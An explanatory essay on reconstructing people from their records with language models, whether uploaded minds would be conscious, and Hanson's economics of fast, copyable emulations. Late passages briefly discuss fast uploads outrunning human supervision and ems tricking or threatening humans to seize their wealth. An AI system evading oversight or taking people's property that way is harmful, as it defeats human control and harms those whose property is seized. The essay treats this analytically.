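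Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, studied where this accuracy comes from. They subtracted the average answer to each question, leaving only how each person differs from the average. Using questions that people had answered twice, they estimated that 61% of the variation in these differences is stable and the rest is noise. Most of the stable part is specific to particular questions. For example, Irene might be stricter than most people about punctuality but more relaxed about swearing. The language model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. In all four datasets they examined, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model.

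Some of the failure is due to the models. Ahn and colleagues also trained a simple statistical model on the same records, together with other people's answers to each question. In one dataset, it explained 15% of the variation between people, compared with 5% for the language model. The records therefore contained more information about each person than the language model used. Both models they fine-tuned on human answers became worse at telling individuals apart.

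These results seem to conflict with those of Park and colleagues, whose model beat guessing the most common answer by up to 13.5 percentage points. The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. Park and colleagues asked about politics, religion and family, which people had often discussed in their interviews. The transcripts contained the answer to about a tenth of the questions and some basis for inferring the answer to another four tenths. Ahn and colleagues' language model also predicted people's support for policies much better than their answers on other subjects. A reconstruction seems to work best on topics close to what the person has already talked about.

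### Fooling a friend

Relatives probably care more about whether a reconstruction jokes like the person they knew than whether it has the same views on taxation. Wellyanto and colleagues tested a reconstruction of the lead author on 20 of his friends, who had known him for 2 to 13 years. In each game, a friend chatted with two anonymous players for up to ten minutes, then said which one was him. In ten games, the players were the reconstruction and another friend pretending to be him, and the judges chose the reconstruction seven times. In 20 games, the players were the reconstruction and the lead author, and the judges chose the lead author 13 times. With so few games, both results are compatible with guessing.

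The game is also hard for the judges. In 30 earlier games without AI, judges tried to tell someone they knew well from a mutual friend imitating that person, and succeeded only 17 times. The organisers gave them a topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and banned unrelated personal questions, which a suspicious relative would ask first.

Some of the friends did complain of too many emojis and a greeting that appeared three times in the same format. One said the real man would have pushed back when called incompetent. Another recognised the real man because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. The reconstruction was given the same exchange but didn't make the connection.

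Guo and colleagues asked seven of their volunteer's acquaintances and five strangers to rank real and imitated replies by how likely he was to have written them. The acquaintances most often ranked his real replies first. The strangers, who had read only a basic profile of him, ranked one imitation's replies above his own. A reconstruction of a public figure could therefore convince most of the public but not the person's family. Adding older messages made the imitations more like his real replies, but only for messages up to about eight years old, perhaps because he had changed since then.

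### The information argument

Suppose somebody had recorded every word Irene ever spoke. At 16,000 words a day for 80 years, that is about 470 million words. If each word carries 10 bits, the record holds 4.7 billion bits, or about 0.6 gigabytes.

Her brain has at least 180 trillion synapses. If each synapse can have one of 26 distinguishable strengths, it stores log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits, and together they store about 100 terabytes. That is about 180,000 times as much as the record, not counting the information about which neurons the synapses connect.

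A record of n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities. On these figures, Irene's synapses could be in any of 2 to the power of 850 trillion states, and the record can narrow these down by a factor of only 2 to the power of 4.7 billion. An enormous number of different brains would fit everything she ever said, and no amount of intelligence could tell which was hers. In *Man on the brain* (2012), Sandberg allowed the reconstructor unlimited computing power but no access to the nervous system, and still thought it implausible that stored email, life recordings, personality quizzes and a genome would be enough.

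Real archives are much smaller than Irene's imaginary one. Wellyanto's includes about 169,000 messages that he sent. At eight words each, they hold less than 2 megabytes of information by the same measure, or about 1/350 as much as a lifetime's speech. Video files are much bigger, but most of their data describes things like wallpaper and lighting.

Defenders of reconstruction can reply that it needs only the information that is distinctive of Irene and relevant to who she is, not a specification of her whole brain. Much of what her synapses store is common to everyone who can see, walk and hold a conversation, and a language model has already learned some of it from other people's writing. Many different arrangements of synapses may also produce the same behaviour. Nobody knows how much of the information is distinctive and relevant, but if it is less than one part in 180,000 of the total,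 a complete record of her speech would be big enough to hold it.

Even a large enough record might leave out important parts of a person's life. Irene may have said "good morning" 30,000 times and never mentioned the afternoon she nearly drowned when she was nine. A model can infer some of what is missing, but Ahn and colleagues' results suggest that current models are bad at inferring what is peculiar to one person, even from hundreds of their answers.

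When inference fails, a language model tends to make something up, as the model trained on a diary does in Zanichelli and colleagues' example. An invented childhood memory could be consistent with every page of the diary, so checking it against the diary would not expose it. Turchin's reconstruction included the false claim that he had been thinking about the risks of AI since the 1990s. He could correct it, but nobody could correct a similar mistake about Irene's private thoughts after her death.

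### A partial continuation, or a seed

Turchin and Sitelew presume that a sideload isn't conscious. They admit that it lacks personal details and anything at the level of neurons, and say it is neither a copy nor an upload. Yet they call sideloading the only technology for immortality that already works. They argue that it is cheap, available now and likely to improve. They recommend preparing longer prompts than today's models can handle, because language models get better while the person's records stay the same.

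A better model would probably make fuller use of the records, as the statistical model did in Ahn and colleagues' comparison. But it would have no new facts about Irene, and the details it made up would be more convincing. If survival requires the same living brain, no reconstruction can provide it. If it requires only that her memories and character continue, a reconstruction would still lack most of the memories that never got into her records.

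The hope that a reconstruction could be a starting point for later repair makes more sense if the brain survives too. Irene's letters and recordings could help technicians check an emulation of her, or choose between two ways of repairing a damaged part of the scan, but most of the information would come from her brain. If the brain is gone, a future repairer would have to invent whatever the records leave out.

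### Chatbots of the dead

Eugenia Kuyda, who later launched the companion app Replika, made an early chatbot of this kind from the messages of her friend Roman Mazurenko, who died in 2015. GOTOpia's *From Human Promise to Digital Twin*, a developer's summary of their own talk, describes making a digital version of a dying man, Stephan Martinussen, for his wife and son, at the couple's request. The developer reports that early attempts failed and that the breakthrough came from predicting Martinussen's choices from his personality instead of storing his memories. The same principles now underlie a product called Extra Mind. Ahn and colleagues' findings give some reason to doubt this approach, because general tendencies accounted for only about a tenth of what was stable and individual in people's answers.

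*Recreation of EA pioneer Igor Kiriluk* describes one case in much more detail. Kiriluk, a Russian researcher and transhumanist, died suddenly in September 2022. In January 2026 a close friend dreamed that a reconstruction of Kiriluk had called him, and an acquaintance started building one. The acquaintance collected about 4,000 pages of private messages, scientific papers and other records, and Kiriluk's mother contributed memories and photographs. The system runs more than 25 software steps to produce each reply. It costs about $110–120 a month, and someone has to correct its errors every day.

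The friend who had the dream thought the chatbot captured Kiriluk's style, slang and interests very well. Others disliked it, mostly because of their religion or their views on consciousness. The chatbot often forgets things and keeps bringing up his unfinished PhD. When someone told an early version that an article of his had already come out, it agreed, but in later conversations it still said it should finish the article.

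The reconstruction also mentions itching legs and rising blood sugar. A software step picks these complaints at random, and after using the one about blood sugar, it waits 25 messages before repeating it. A grieving relative who didn't know this could easily take the remark as a sign that he was still suffering.

Kiriluk's mother treats the reconstruction as her son. One commenter found this extreme and said he wouldn't encourage it. The maker replied that a strong emotional reaction was to be expected and not bad in itself. Neither had evidence about how she would be in a year. Research on how these chatbots affect grief still relies heavily on individual cases and small interview studies, which cannot show whether they ease mourning or prolong it. Making one can also be hard. Wellyanto and colleagues' lead author had to reread conversations with former partners and with friends who had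 since died.

Unlike Martinussen, Kiriluk could not give his consent. The maker had permission from his mother, who holds the rights to his data, and guessed that Kiriluk would have agreed. That is a better guess than it would be for most people, since Kiriluk had been a transhumanist for nearly twenty years and his brain is in cold storage. Asking the reconstruction would not settle the matter. A commenter on the online version of *Sideloading*, who refuses to be reconstructed, argues that consent given afterwards by a sideload is worthless because its makers can easily get it to say yes. Turchin agreed that consent should come with conditions. He also warned that fewer than 100 facts might be enough to recreate a person in pain, and suggested that people who object could post false facts about themselves online to make an accurate reconstruction harder.

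A person's private messages also involve the people they talked to. The archive that Wellyanto and colleagues used included 2,949 people besides the author, none of whom had explicitly agreed to take part. The team removed names and destroyed the data afterwards, but a family or a company might not. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read a user's Apple Messages, and critics objected that the other person in each conversation gets no notice and cannot opt out. Even if Irene agreed in writing to a reconstruction, it would still draw on what her sister had told her in confidence.

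## Would an upload be conscious?

An upload might behave exactly as the original person did and feel nothing. The best-known argument that an accurate upload would be conscious comes from the philosopher David Chalmers's 1995 paper *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache hurts. His opponents think that experience requires a particular physical structure or a living body, and an ordinary computer has neither.

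### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers defends a principle he calls organizational invariance. A system's functional organization consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs. According to the principle, two systems with the same functional organization have the same experiences, whatever they are made of, if the match is detailed enough to determine how they would behave in any situation. He thinks a neuron-by-neuron match to the brain is probably detailed enough.

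To argue for this, he supposes that it is false. Imagine Robot, a system of silicon chips that has the same organisation as Chalmers but no experience. A long series of cases connects the two, each with a few more neurons replaced by chips that do the same job. At one end, Chalmers is watching a basketball game with a throbbing headache and enjoying the bright red and yellow uniforms. At the other, Robot behaves in just the same way and experiences nothing. The argument then needs five premises:

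1. A chip could do everything a neuron does that affects the rest of the brain.
2. Replacing neurons with such chips would leave the person's behaviour and judgements unchanged.
3. If Robot has no experience, then experience must either vanish suddenly or fade somewhere along the series.
4. It would not vanish suddenly, because a single neuron would then make the difference between vivid experience and none.
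5. It would not fade, because a rational, conscious person halfway along would then be wrong about nearly everything they were experiencing.

Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips, a few at a time, until the result is Robot, a silicon system that functions just as the person did. He calls the person halfway through this process Joe. If experience fades along the way, Joe sees a tepid pink but insists that the uniforms in front of him are bright red, and complains of a throbbing headache when he feels only a twinge. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes Robot must be conscious.

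Robot might still see blue where Chalmers sees red, so Chalmers adds a second argument. He divides the replacement into ten equal steps. Red and blue are so different that at least one step must change the experience enough that a person would normally notice. He then imagines surgeons installing the silicon version of that tenth of the brain as a backup, with a switch. Each time someone flips the switch, the patient's experience of an apple changes from red to blue or back, and the qualia "dance". But the patient's organisation stays the same, so the patient notices nothing, even while staring at the apple. Chalmers originally thought this was the stronger argument, but Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports that Chalmers now prefers the fading version.

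These arguments concern the laws of nature, so Chalmers can allow that a Robot without experience is logically possible. He doesn't claim that experience is nothing more than function. He also admits that the switch cannot rule out that a change of speed alters experience, because a circuit that runs much faster or slower than a brain cannot take over part of one. He thinks such an effect is unlikely.

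The principle covers an upload made from slices of a dead brain as well as one made gradually, because it depends only on the finished system's organisation. But an ordinary computer doesn't have one chip for each neuron. Its processors update billions of modelled neurons by working through numbers in memory. To address this, Chalmers imagines tiny people replacing the neurons, then doubling up on their tasks and keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one clerk does all the work. If the marks on paper preserve the brain's causal organisation, he accepts that the whole system has experiences, although the clerk doesn't share them. Anyone who accepts that a brain made of chips would be conscious, but not that the clerk's system would be, should doubt that the argument applies to uploads on ordinary computers.

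### Could experience fade unnoticed?

Joe's behaviour stays the same by the set-up, since each chip sends the same signals as the neuron it replaced and his tongue and lips therefore receive the same commands. To conclude that his judgements also stay the same, we must assume that judgements depend on how the brain functions. The philosopher John Searle imagined a patient who realises that he is going blind and wants to say so, but hears his own voice report a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could be thinking this, since the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the chips. The reply is convincing unless thoughts can change while everything the brain does stays the same.

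The fifth premise is weaker. Chalmers says Joe is a rational person with no malfunction. As Mogensen recounts, the philosopher Ned Block objects that Joe's ability to examine his own experience is failing completely, which sounds like a malfunction. Chalmers can call Joe healthy because Joe functions like a healthy person, but that assumes function is what matters. People with Anton syndrome are blind but insist they can see. Chalmers answers that, unlike Joe, they have impaired reasoning, but the syndrome still shows that a conscious person can be badly wrong about their experience.

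Another problem is that our evidence that rational people can usually tell what they are experiencing comes from people with ordinary brains. Nobody has met a person whose brain is half silicon. Someone who already distrusts Robot's reports needs a reason to trust Joe's, since the same pattern of signals produces both.

Mogensen tries to avoid both fading and sudden disappearance. Suppose consciousness is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and a brain has to consist of living tissue. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that the thing in Joe's skull counts as a brain. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle in which gold gradually replaces the bronze. At some point there is no fact about whether it is a bronze statue, but it never becomes a bronze of somebody else. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether Joe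 has the original vivid experience, but he never definitely has a dim one, so he is never a conscious person who is wrong about his experience.

For this to work, Mogensen has to accept that it can be indeterminate whether somebody is conscious, which many philosophers find hard to believe. He also has to assume that experience comes as a whole. Otherwise surgeons could replace only the neurons for vision, leaving Joe definitely conscious, definitely without visual experience and unaware of the loss. Mogensen shows that a biological view of consciousness can survive the replacement argument, but he gives little independent reason to hold that view. The replacement argument makes it harder to deny that function determines experience, but doesn't prove that it does.

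### Simulated storms

Searle also argued against conscious computers by pointing out that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. He thought brains cause consciousness through their physical powers, as storms cause puddles. In his view, a computer that models those powers only manipulates symbols, which isn't enough for it to understand or feel anything.

The usual reply is that some things do survive simulation. A simulated calculator really adds, because adding is just following the right steps. So the storm example doesn't settle the question until we know whether consciousness is more like wetness or addition. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to specify what a simulation would have to share with a brain. The simulation's internal states must be real physical differences that affect what the system does next, not labels chosen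 by an observer. If someone disturbs one internal part, the others must respond as the matching parts of the brain would.

A film of a brain fails this test because altering one frame doesn't change the next. A connectome stored in a file fails because nothing happens in it. A rock also fails, even though someone could match its changing states to the steps of any program. An ordinary computer running an emulation might pass or fail, depending on how its hardware and software are organised. If it passes, and if consciousness depends only on this kind of organisation, the upload has the same experiences as the brain. Kanai and Ma present this as a theorem but acknowledge that it follows almost immediately from their definitions.

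They also consider imperfect copies, which every real upload would be. If experience is stable under small changes in organisation, then

difference in experience ≤ L × difference in organisation

where L is a constant. If L is small, an upload with slightly wrong synapses would have slightly different experiences from Irene's. If L is huge, a tiny error could matter a great deal. Nobody knows how to measure L, since that would require measuring differences in experience.

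Kanai and Ma want anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious to name the structure it lacks. That is reasonable, but functionalists must likewise show that organisation is enough for consciousness.

### The program and the machine

According to integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, a conscious system must have causal power over itself as a single whole. Φ (phi) measures how much the whole does beyond what its parts do separately. A system without feedback has a Φ of zero, while a brain, with its dense feedback loops, should have a high Φ. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015) explains why the theory's supporters expect computers to have a low Φ. Each transistor depends on only a few others, so the machine breaks down into many tiny systems instead of forming a single whole, whatever program it runs.

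According to integrated information theory (IIT), two systems can do the same things but differ in experience. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three networks of three on-off units each that pass through the same sequence of states but have different causal structures. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues applied the theory to a basic computer perfectly simulating another small system. They found that the computer did not share the simulated system's causal structure, whatever that system did. They conclude that a computer could simulate our behaviour, and possibly our neurons, without having our experiences.

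IIT does not require living tissue for consciousness. Albantakis and Tononi (2021), in *What we are is more than what we do*, accept that a silicon brain would be conscious if its physical causal structure were very similar to a natural brain's. An emulation might therefore become conscious if it were moved to different hardware, even if all its equations and numbers stayed the same. The new hardware would need physical parts that influence one another as neurons do, with wiring replacing the program's instructions. A chip that used one circuit to update many neurons in turn, to save space, might not be conscious.

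Irene's upload could therefore feel nothing on rented GPUs and then become conscious on the new machine, while telling her nephew on both days that it felt fine. This is the dancing qualia case applied to a whole person. Someone unsure whether functionalism or IIT is right could insist on brain-like hardware, which might satisfy both theories.

Kanai and Ma question two assumptions behind IIT's conclusion about computers. The first is that the units of analysis must be pieces of hardware. Combinations of those pieces might better describe the machine's own organisation. The second is IIT's rule that a system can be conscious at only one level of detail. Without that rule, a simulation might be conscious at the level of its modelled neurons, regardless of what was true at the level of the transistors.

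Shanahan uses gradual replacement to argue against IIT. He imagines tiny machines secretly moving Tononi's brain activity to an outside computer. The resulting "Twin Tononi" still defends IIT and insists that he is conscious. If he learned the truth, he would probably give up his theory before that claim. Shanahan then asks whether an IIT supporter would accept $10,000 to be tortured while running on the computer, with the memory wiped before the biological brain took over again. He doubts that anyone would agree.

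The refusal would prove little, since a supporter who was 90% sure of IIT would still face a 10% chance of real torture. Shanahan's better point is that nobody bases their claim to be conscious on a measurement of their brain's Φ. The original and the twin make that claim through matching chains of causes, so it is hard to see why only one of them is entitled to it. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) mentions a reply in defense of IIT, that first-person experience validates the reports of healthy adults and would be missing in the substituted system. This is consistent, but it doesn't help someone who is trying to find out whether he is the original or the twin.

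### Living bodies

Biological naturalists think that only living things can be conscious. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. A cell constantly uses energy to repair and maintain itself. An emulation could simulate this process, but the simulated metabolism wouldn't power or maintain the computer, which would run just as well without it. Seth thinks artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trajectories but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. An upload would be much more brain-like than a language model, so on his view it would have a better chance of being conscious, though it still wouldn't be alive.

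In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner replies that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If the important property is some kind of continuous physical activity, for example, engineers might build it into a machine. Kanai and Ma ask what metabolism does for consciousness that nothing else could. An answer would strengthen Seth's view, but the lack of one doesn't show that the view is false.

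The biologist Johannes Jaeger is much more hostile to uploading. In his 2026 essay, which appeared in Flux as *The myth of mind uploading* and also as *The Cyborg Myth*, he puts the chance that uploading will make anyone immortal at basically zero. He thinks its supporters confuse a neuron with scientists' description of it, which abstracts a few functions from the living cell. Carpenters can replace a ship's planks one by one because each has a fixed job, but a neuron's job keeps changing with its history and surroundings, and Jaeger argues that nobody could list everything it might do. He draws on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who held that no simulation can capture all the possible future behaviour of a living thing.

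Some of these objections don't apply to Chalmers's argument. Jaeger says the replacement argument assumes neurons communicate only by spikes, but Chalmers's chips also handle chemical signals, and he would replace the brain's supporting cells too if they mattered. Jaeger also says any interruption during the swaps would be lethal, but patients have survived operations in which surgeons stopped the brain's electrical activity by cooling it. And by Sandberg and Bostrom's standard, an upload only has to match Irene's brain to within the brain's own noise, not capture everything her neurons could ever do.

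The charge about maps applies to anyone who thinks a stored description of a brain would be conscious. But a running emulation is also a physical process, so whether it is only a map is the point in dispute. Jaeger's stronger objection is that we can't be sure a replacement has captured every function that matters. Current brain models mostly leave out neuromodulators, for instance. Chalmers's principle applies only to a copy with the same organisation as the original, so his argument could be sound and still not apply to Irene's upload.

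### What testimony could show

It seems natural to ask the upload. The value of its answer depends on how likely the same answer would be if it felt nothing:

odds after = odds before × P(answer if conscious) / P(answer if not conscious)

A faithful upload of Irene will say that it is conscious because Irene would have said so. If it is certain to say this whether or not it is conscious, hearing it doesn't change the odds that it is. Someone who thought there was a 40% chance that the upload was conscious should still think so after a long and moving conversation with it.

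The upload's answer is stronger evidence of consciousness if consciousness helps to cause what people say about it. Suppose an observer thinks a machine without feelings would have only a 50% chance of reproducing Irene's talk about her feelings. If the upload succeeds, the observer should raise their estimate that it is conscious from 40% to about 57%. IIT's supporters would not change their estimate, since they already expect a computer without experience to be able to talk this way.

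Replacing part of a brain could also test whether the chips work. Suppose surgeons replace only the neurons Irene uses to see colour, and she says the garden has gone grey. The chips must be failing to do something the neurons did, perhaps because they ignore a chemical signal that nobody thought important. If enough patients noticed no change over years of careful testing, that would be good evidence that the chips do everything the rest of the brain relies on. It would also answer much of Jaeger's doubt about whether such chips are possible.

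It would be less decisive about experience. Chalmers says there is no point in doing his switch experiment, because we already know the patient will report no change. Restoring the original neurons and asking what the patient remembers wouldn't help either, since the chips would have left the same memories. But on almost any theory, Irene would be conscious of her headache and her nephew's voice, so she would not be in Robot's position. People who believe a conscious person would notice losing all colour should find her report persuasive. Those who accept Mogensen's view have no reason to, because on that view colour doesn't disappear separately from the rest of her experience.

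*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* suggests that the dispute will depend on which theory best explains human consciousness, however sophisticated machines become. Experiments on people can test some of IIT's claims, because the structure of feedback differs between parts of the brain and changes in sleep and under anaesthetic. They are less useful for testing whether consciousness requires life, because every human brain consists of living cells, and no experiment on ordinary brains can separate what the cells do from the fact that they are alive.

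## What follows from running minds faster and copying them?

Unlike a living brain, an emulation could be sped up and copied. With fast enough hardware, an upload could live through years in a single day, and anyone who had the file could start a second upload with the same memories. How much this would change society depends on how much each copy costs to run and on the speedup, the ratio of time experienced by the upload to time passing outside.

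### What sets the speed

An emulation advances in small steps. In a detailed model, each step covers a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, so the computer takes 10,000 steps for every second that the upload experiences. At N times real time, it has this long to finish each one:

time per step = 100/N microseconds

The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition estimates how fast an upload could run on 20,000 GPUs. Each chip holds about 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them. The chips must then exchange signals before any of them can start the next step. At five times real time, each step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves about nine for communication. At ten times, each step lasts 10 microseconds, which is less than the update alone takes. The memo therefore puts the limit at about five times real time.

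More chips would cost more money, but they would raise this limit because each chip would have fewer neurons to update. However, at 100 times real time, each step lasts only a microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and come back. The chips might not need to exchange signals at every step, though, because a signal takes roughly a millisecond to pass from one real neuron to the next.

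Heat is a serious problem at higher speeds. At 1,000 times real time, the arithmetic alone would need more than two million of these chips. At up to 700 watts each, they would give off about 1.5 gigawatts, more than the electrical output of most nuclear reactors. The chips would also have to sit very close together, because at that speed light travels only 30 metres during one step of the simulation.

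### Why Hanson expects a thousand

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy run by uploads, called ems, which typically think at about 1,000 times human speed. Hanson assumes that the cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed, up to around a million times human speed. He thinks designers could make ems faster by adding circuits, because a brain has billions of parts working at once, each much slower than an electronic circuit. He has in mind hardware that may be a century away, specialised for emulation and built from circuits that waste very little energy as heat. The memo covers today's general-purpose chips and the networks that join them, so it and Hanson could both be right.

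Hanson chose a speedup of 1,000 for economic reasons, though better hardware would also make it possible. He said on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show that he expects the em economy to double every month. At 1,000 times human speed, a month feels like 83 years. He thinks a mind becomes too inflexible to compete after about that long, so an em can fit a whole career within one doubling, before the jobs change too much.

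The same reasoning gives a much lower speedup if growth is slower. Today's world economy doubles about every 15 years. To experience a century in that time, an em would need to run only about seven times as fast as a human, which is close to the memo's limit.

Hanson has two main arguments for expecting an em economy to double monthly. Factories can already produce their own mass in equipment within months, and an em economy could make workers as quickly as it made machines. Growth also sped up enormously when farming replaced foraging and again when industry replaced farming, so he expects a similar jump. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, the economist Bryan Caplan calls monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He expects zoning laws, scarce resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks to slow growth, and would be amazed if ems even doubled the annual growth rate.

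Caplan's argument is stronger. Two earlier transitions are a tiny sample, and monthly doubling would make the economy about 4,000 times larger in a year. Fast minds would often have to wait for slow physical processes. A batch of lab-grown neurons takes one to three months to mature, which would feel like 80 to 250 years to a scientist running at 1,000 times human speed.

### Life at a thousand times human speed

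The two speedups lead to very different lives:

| Time outside | Experienced at 5 times | Experienced at 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| A three-second sentence | 15 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Eight hours' sleep | 40 hours | 11 months |
| A day | 5 days | 2.7 years |
| A week | 5 weeks | 19 years |
| A year | 5 years | 1,000 years |

Suppose Irene's upload runs at 1,000 times human speed and her nephew rings to ask how she is. For her, his question lasts most of an hour. Text messages are easier because each one arrives whole, but if he takes ten minutes to reply, she waits a week. If he rings every Sunday, she lives 19 years between calls.

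She could slow down to talk to him, but for every hour she spends at his speed, her friends among the uploads live through six weeks without her. He can't speed up, so she has to choose which relationships to neglect.

Even uploads of the same speed would need to live near each other. Hanson calculates that uploads running at 1,000 times human speed can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if their hardware is within about 15 kilometres of each other. A signal makes that round trip in a ten-thousandth of a second, which feels to them like a tenth of a second. Between London and New York, the delay through an optical fibre would feel like nearly a minute. He therefore expects uploads to crowd into a few dense cities. He also expects them to cluster at standard speeds, each about eight times as fast as the one below it, with the faster groups having higher status.

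Copies would also grow apart quickly. If Irene's upload makes a copy and meets it again a week later, each will have had 19 years of different work and friends. They share everything up to the moment of copying, but they might be more like sisters who left home long ago than one person in two places. Hanson expects copies of the same person to trust one another more than families or identical twins do. That seems plausible for copies a few hours old, but much less so after 19 years apart.

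Uploads running a thousand times faster than biological humans would have to make most of their own culture. They could play our old films at any speed, but a biological novelist who finished a book every year would give them one every thousand years of their time. In six months of our time, they would go through 500 years, about as long as the time since Henry VIII, of changes in slang, jokes and politics.

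Supervision would suffer most. If a team of uploads ran at a thousand times human speed, more than seven years would pass for them between a biological manager leaving work at five on Friday and returning at nine on Monday. Even at work, she could listen to only a thousandth of what any one of them said. She could pause the team until she had checked its work, but an employer paying for speed would be tempted to skip the checks. She could also appoint other fast uploads as inspectors, but she would then have to trust them. At five times human speed, the same weekend would last about 13 days for the team, which an ordinary manager could probably cope with.

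### Training one worker and copying many

Hanson's account of the economy starts with the time it takes to train workers. If a person trains for 20 years and works for 40, each year of work requires half a year of training. If an employer copies the trained person a thousand times and every copy works for 40 years, this falls to about four hours. Employers could also train many candidates and copy only the best one.

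The obvious weakness of copying a mind is that every copy shares the original's blind spots. Hanson thinks most innovation would still come from many small improvements, as it has before. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he reports that Caplan expects the opposite because ems would be so alike, and says he has no idea what Caplan is thinking. Caplan may simply be reasoning that identical engineers would tend to notice the same small improvements.

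Hanson describes workers called "spurs", copies made for a single task that often lasts about an hour, after which they stop or retire. A spur starts rested and finishes before it needs sleep or a holiday, so it spends nearly all of its running time working. He estimates that this cuts costs by a factor of two or three. Anything the spur learned is lost unless it leaves notes.

Many people would regard ending a spur as killing someone. Hanson thinks ems would see it as choosing not to remember part of their day. If Irene makes ten spurs after breakfast, each remembers agreeing to this and then finds that it is one of those who will stop at ten o'clock. Some might change their minds. Hanson can reply that employers would copy people who don't, and that a few such people would be enough because each could be copied many times. Employers would then have enough willing workers, but the moral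 objection would remain, because those workers might be wrong to think that ending a spur isn't death.

### Why wages would fall

Suppose it costs $10 an hour to run an upload who can program, and programming pays $60 an hour. Anyone allowed to copy the upload can make $50 an hour by running another copy. People will keep adding copies until the pay falls close to $10, and biological programmers, who have to buy food and pay rent, will lose their jobs as it falls.

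Hanson's prediction about wages depends on competition. If every programmer were a copy of one person, the copies could agree to limit their numbers and keep their pay high. He thinks that about 1,000 scanned people, along with 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, would be enough to bring almost all wages within roughly a factor of four of the hardware cost. Ems would be poor in that they would work perhaps 12 hours a day to pay for their own running, though they need never be hungry or ill. Even Caplan accepts the basic mechanism. Writing for Econlib, he called the theory that population growth drives wages to subsistence a colossal failure for biological people, but thought it would apply once minds could be copied like software.

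None of this could begin at the running costs estimated earlier, which would make an hour of an upload's work 40 to 200 times as expensive as a senior professional's. Governments might also restrict copying. Hanson concedes that strong global coordination could prevent his scenario, but thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage. That would be true if an upload ran on a cheap device, but illegal copies would be much easier to find if each occupied 20,000 GPUs.

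Caplan doubts that ems would earn wages. According to Hanson's *Caplan Debate Status*, he expects them to start out as slaves, because most people wouldn't regard them as human and biological humans would decide which brains to copy. Hanson answers that slavery would bring little profit when wages barely cover the cost of hardware. But this holds only after wages have fallen, so the first owners of ems would have the most to gain from not paying them. The political scientist Henry Farrell, writing in Washington Monthly, found no consistent answer in Hanson's book to whether ems are free agents or slaves.

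Biological humans would lose their wages too, but Hanson expects those who own property or shares to get rich as the economy grows. Baum (2017), in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, thinks this is too optimistic, since ems that outperformed us could trick or threaten us into giving up our wealth. Caplan argues that because many generations of ems would pass in one human year, even a 0.5% chance that each generation seizes human property adds up to about 40% a year. That requires about 100 generations a year. At 1,000 times human speed and 25 years to a generation, there would be 40, and the chance of seizure would still be about 18% a year.

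### A few hundred ancestors

When copying is cheap, an employer can hire more copies of the best candidate and has no reason to hire the second-best. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. On The Jim Rutt Show, he described most ems as descending from a few hundred people. He compares them to today's Olympic champions and heads of state.

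Caplan thinks employers would instead choose the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who never complain. He first estimated that this would make at least 90% of the book's details wrong. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages, and Caplan lowered his estimate to 80%. By Hanson's count, Caplan disagreed with 12 of the 19 claims on which Caplan gave a clear judgment, and half of those disagreements came from one assumption, that workers would be docile.

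Hanson points out that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and he asked Caplan for research showing otherwise. But those people can resign, bargain and start their own firms, so they are poor evidence about which workers an employer would copy if the copies could do none of these things. The first clans might also come from whoever was available. Hanson expects the first scans to kill people at the peak of their careers, but someone near the end of her life, like Irene, has much less to lose.

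### Doubts about the method

Hanson built his scenario by assuming uploads exist and applying standard results from economics and other social sciences. Baum welcomes the attempt but finds some of the steps strained. For instance, Hanson supports a claim about the benefits of large em cities with an article about the size of Amazon's data centres. Baum also notes that ems adopt prediction markets, which Hanson has long promoted for humans. Farrell doubts that competition quickly finds the most efficient arrangement, because firms today seem to grow alike through politics and imitation at least as much as through competition.

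A long chain of plausible steps can also be improbable as a whole. If a scenario depends on ten independent claims that are each 80% likely, the chance that all of them are true is about 11%. Sandberg discusses this problem in *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em* and quotes Hanson's own odds. Hanson gives his exact scenario much less than one chance in a thousand, but expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of futures that meet his main assumptions and at least 10% of all futures.

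The claims about training costs and wages depend only on cheap copying and competition, so they are much more likely to be right than the claims about cities or speeds. Sandberg also thinks that the economics of copyable labour are fairly robust and that they apply to AI as well as to uploads.

### If AI does the work more cheaply

Hanson assumes that AI will be less than halfway to human ability when the first ems arrive. He asked AI researchers how far their subfields had come in 20 years, and they typically answered 5 to 10% of the way. At that rate, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries in total. This assumption looks like the book's weakest now that many forecasts put AGI in the 2030s.

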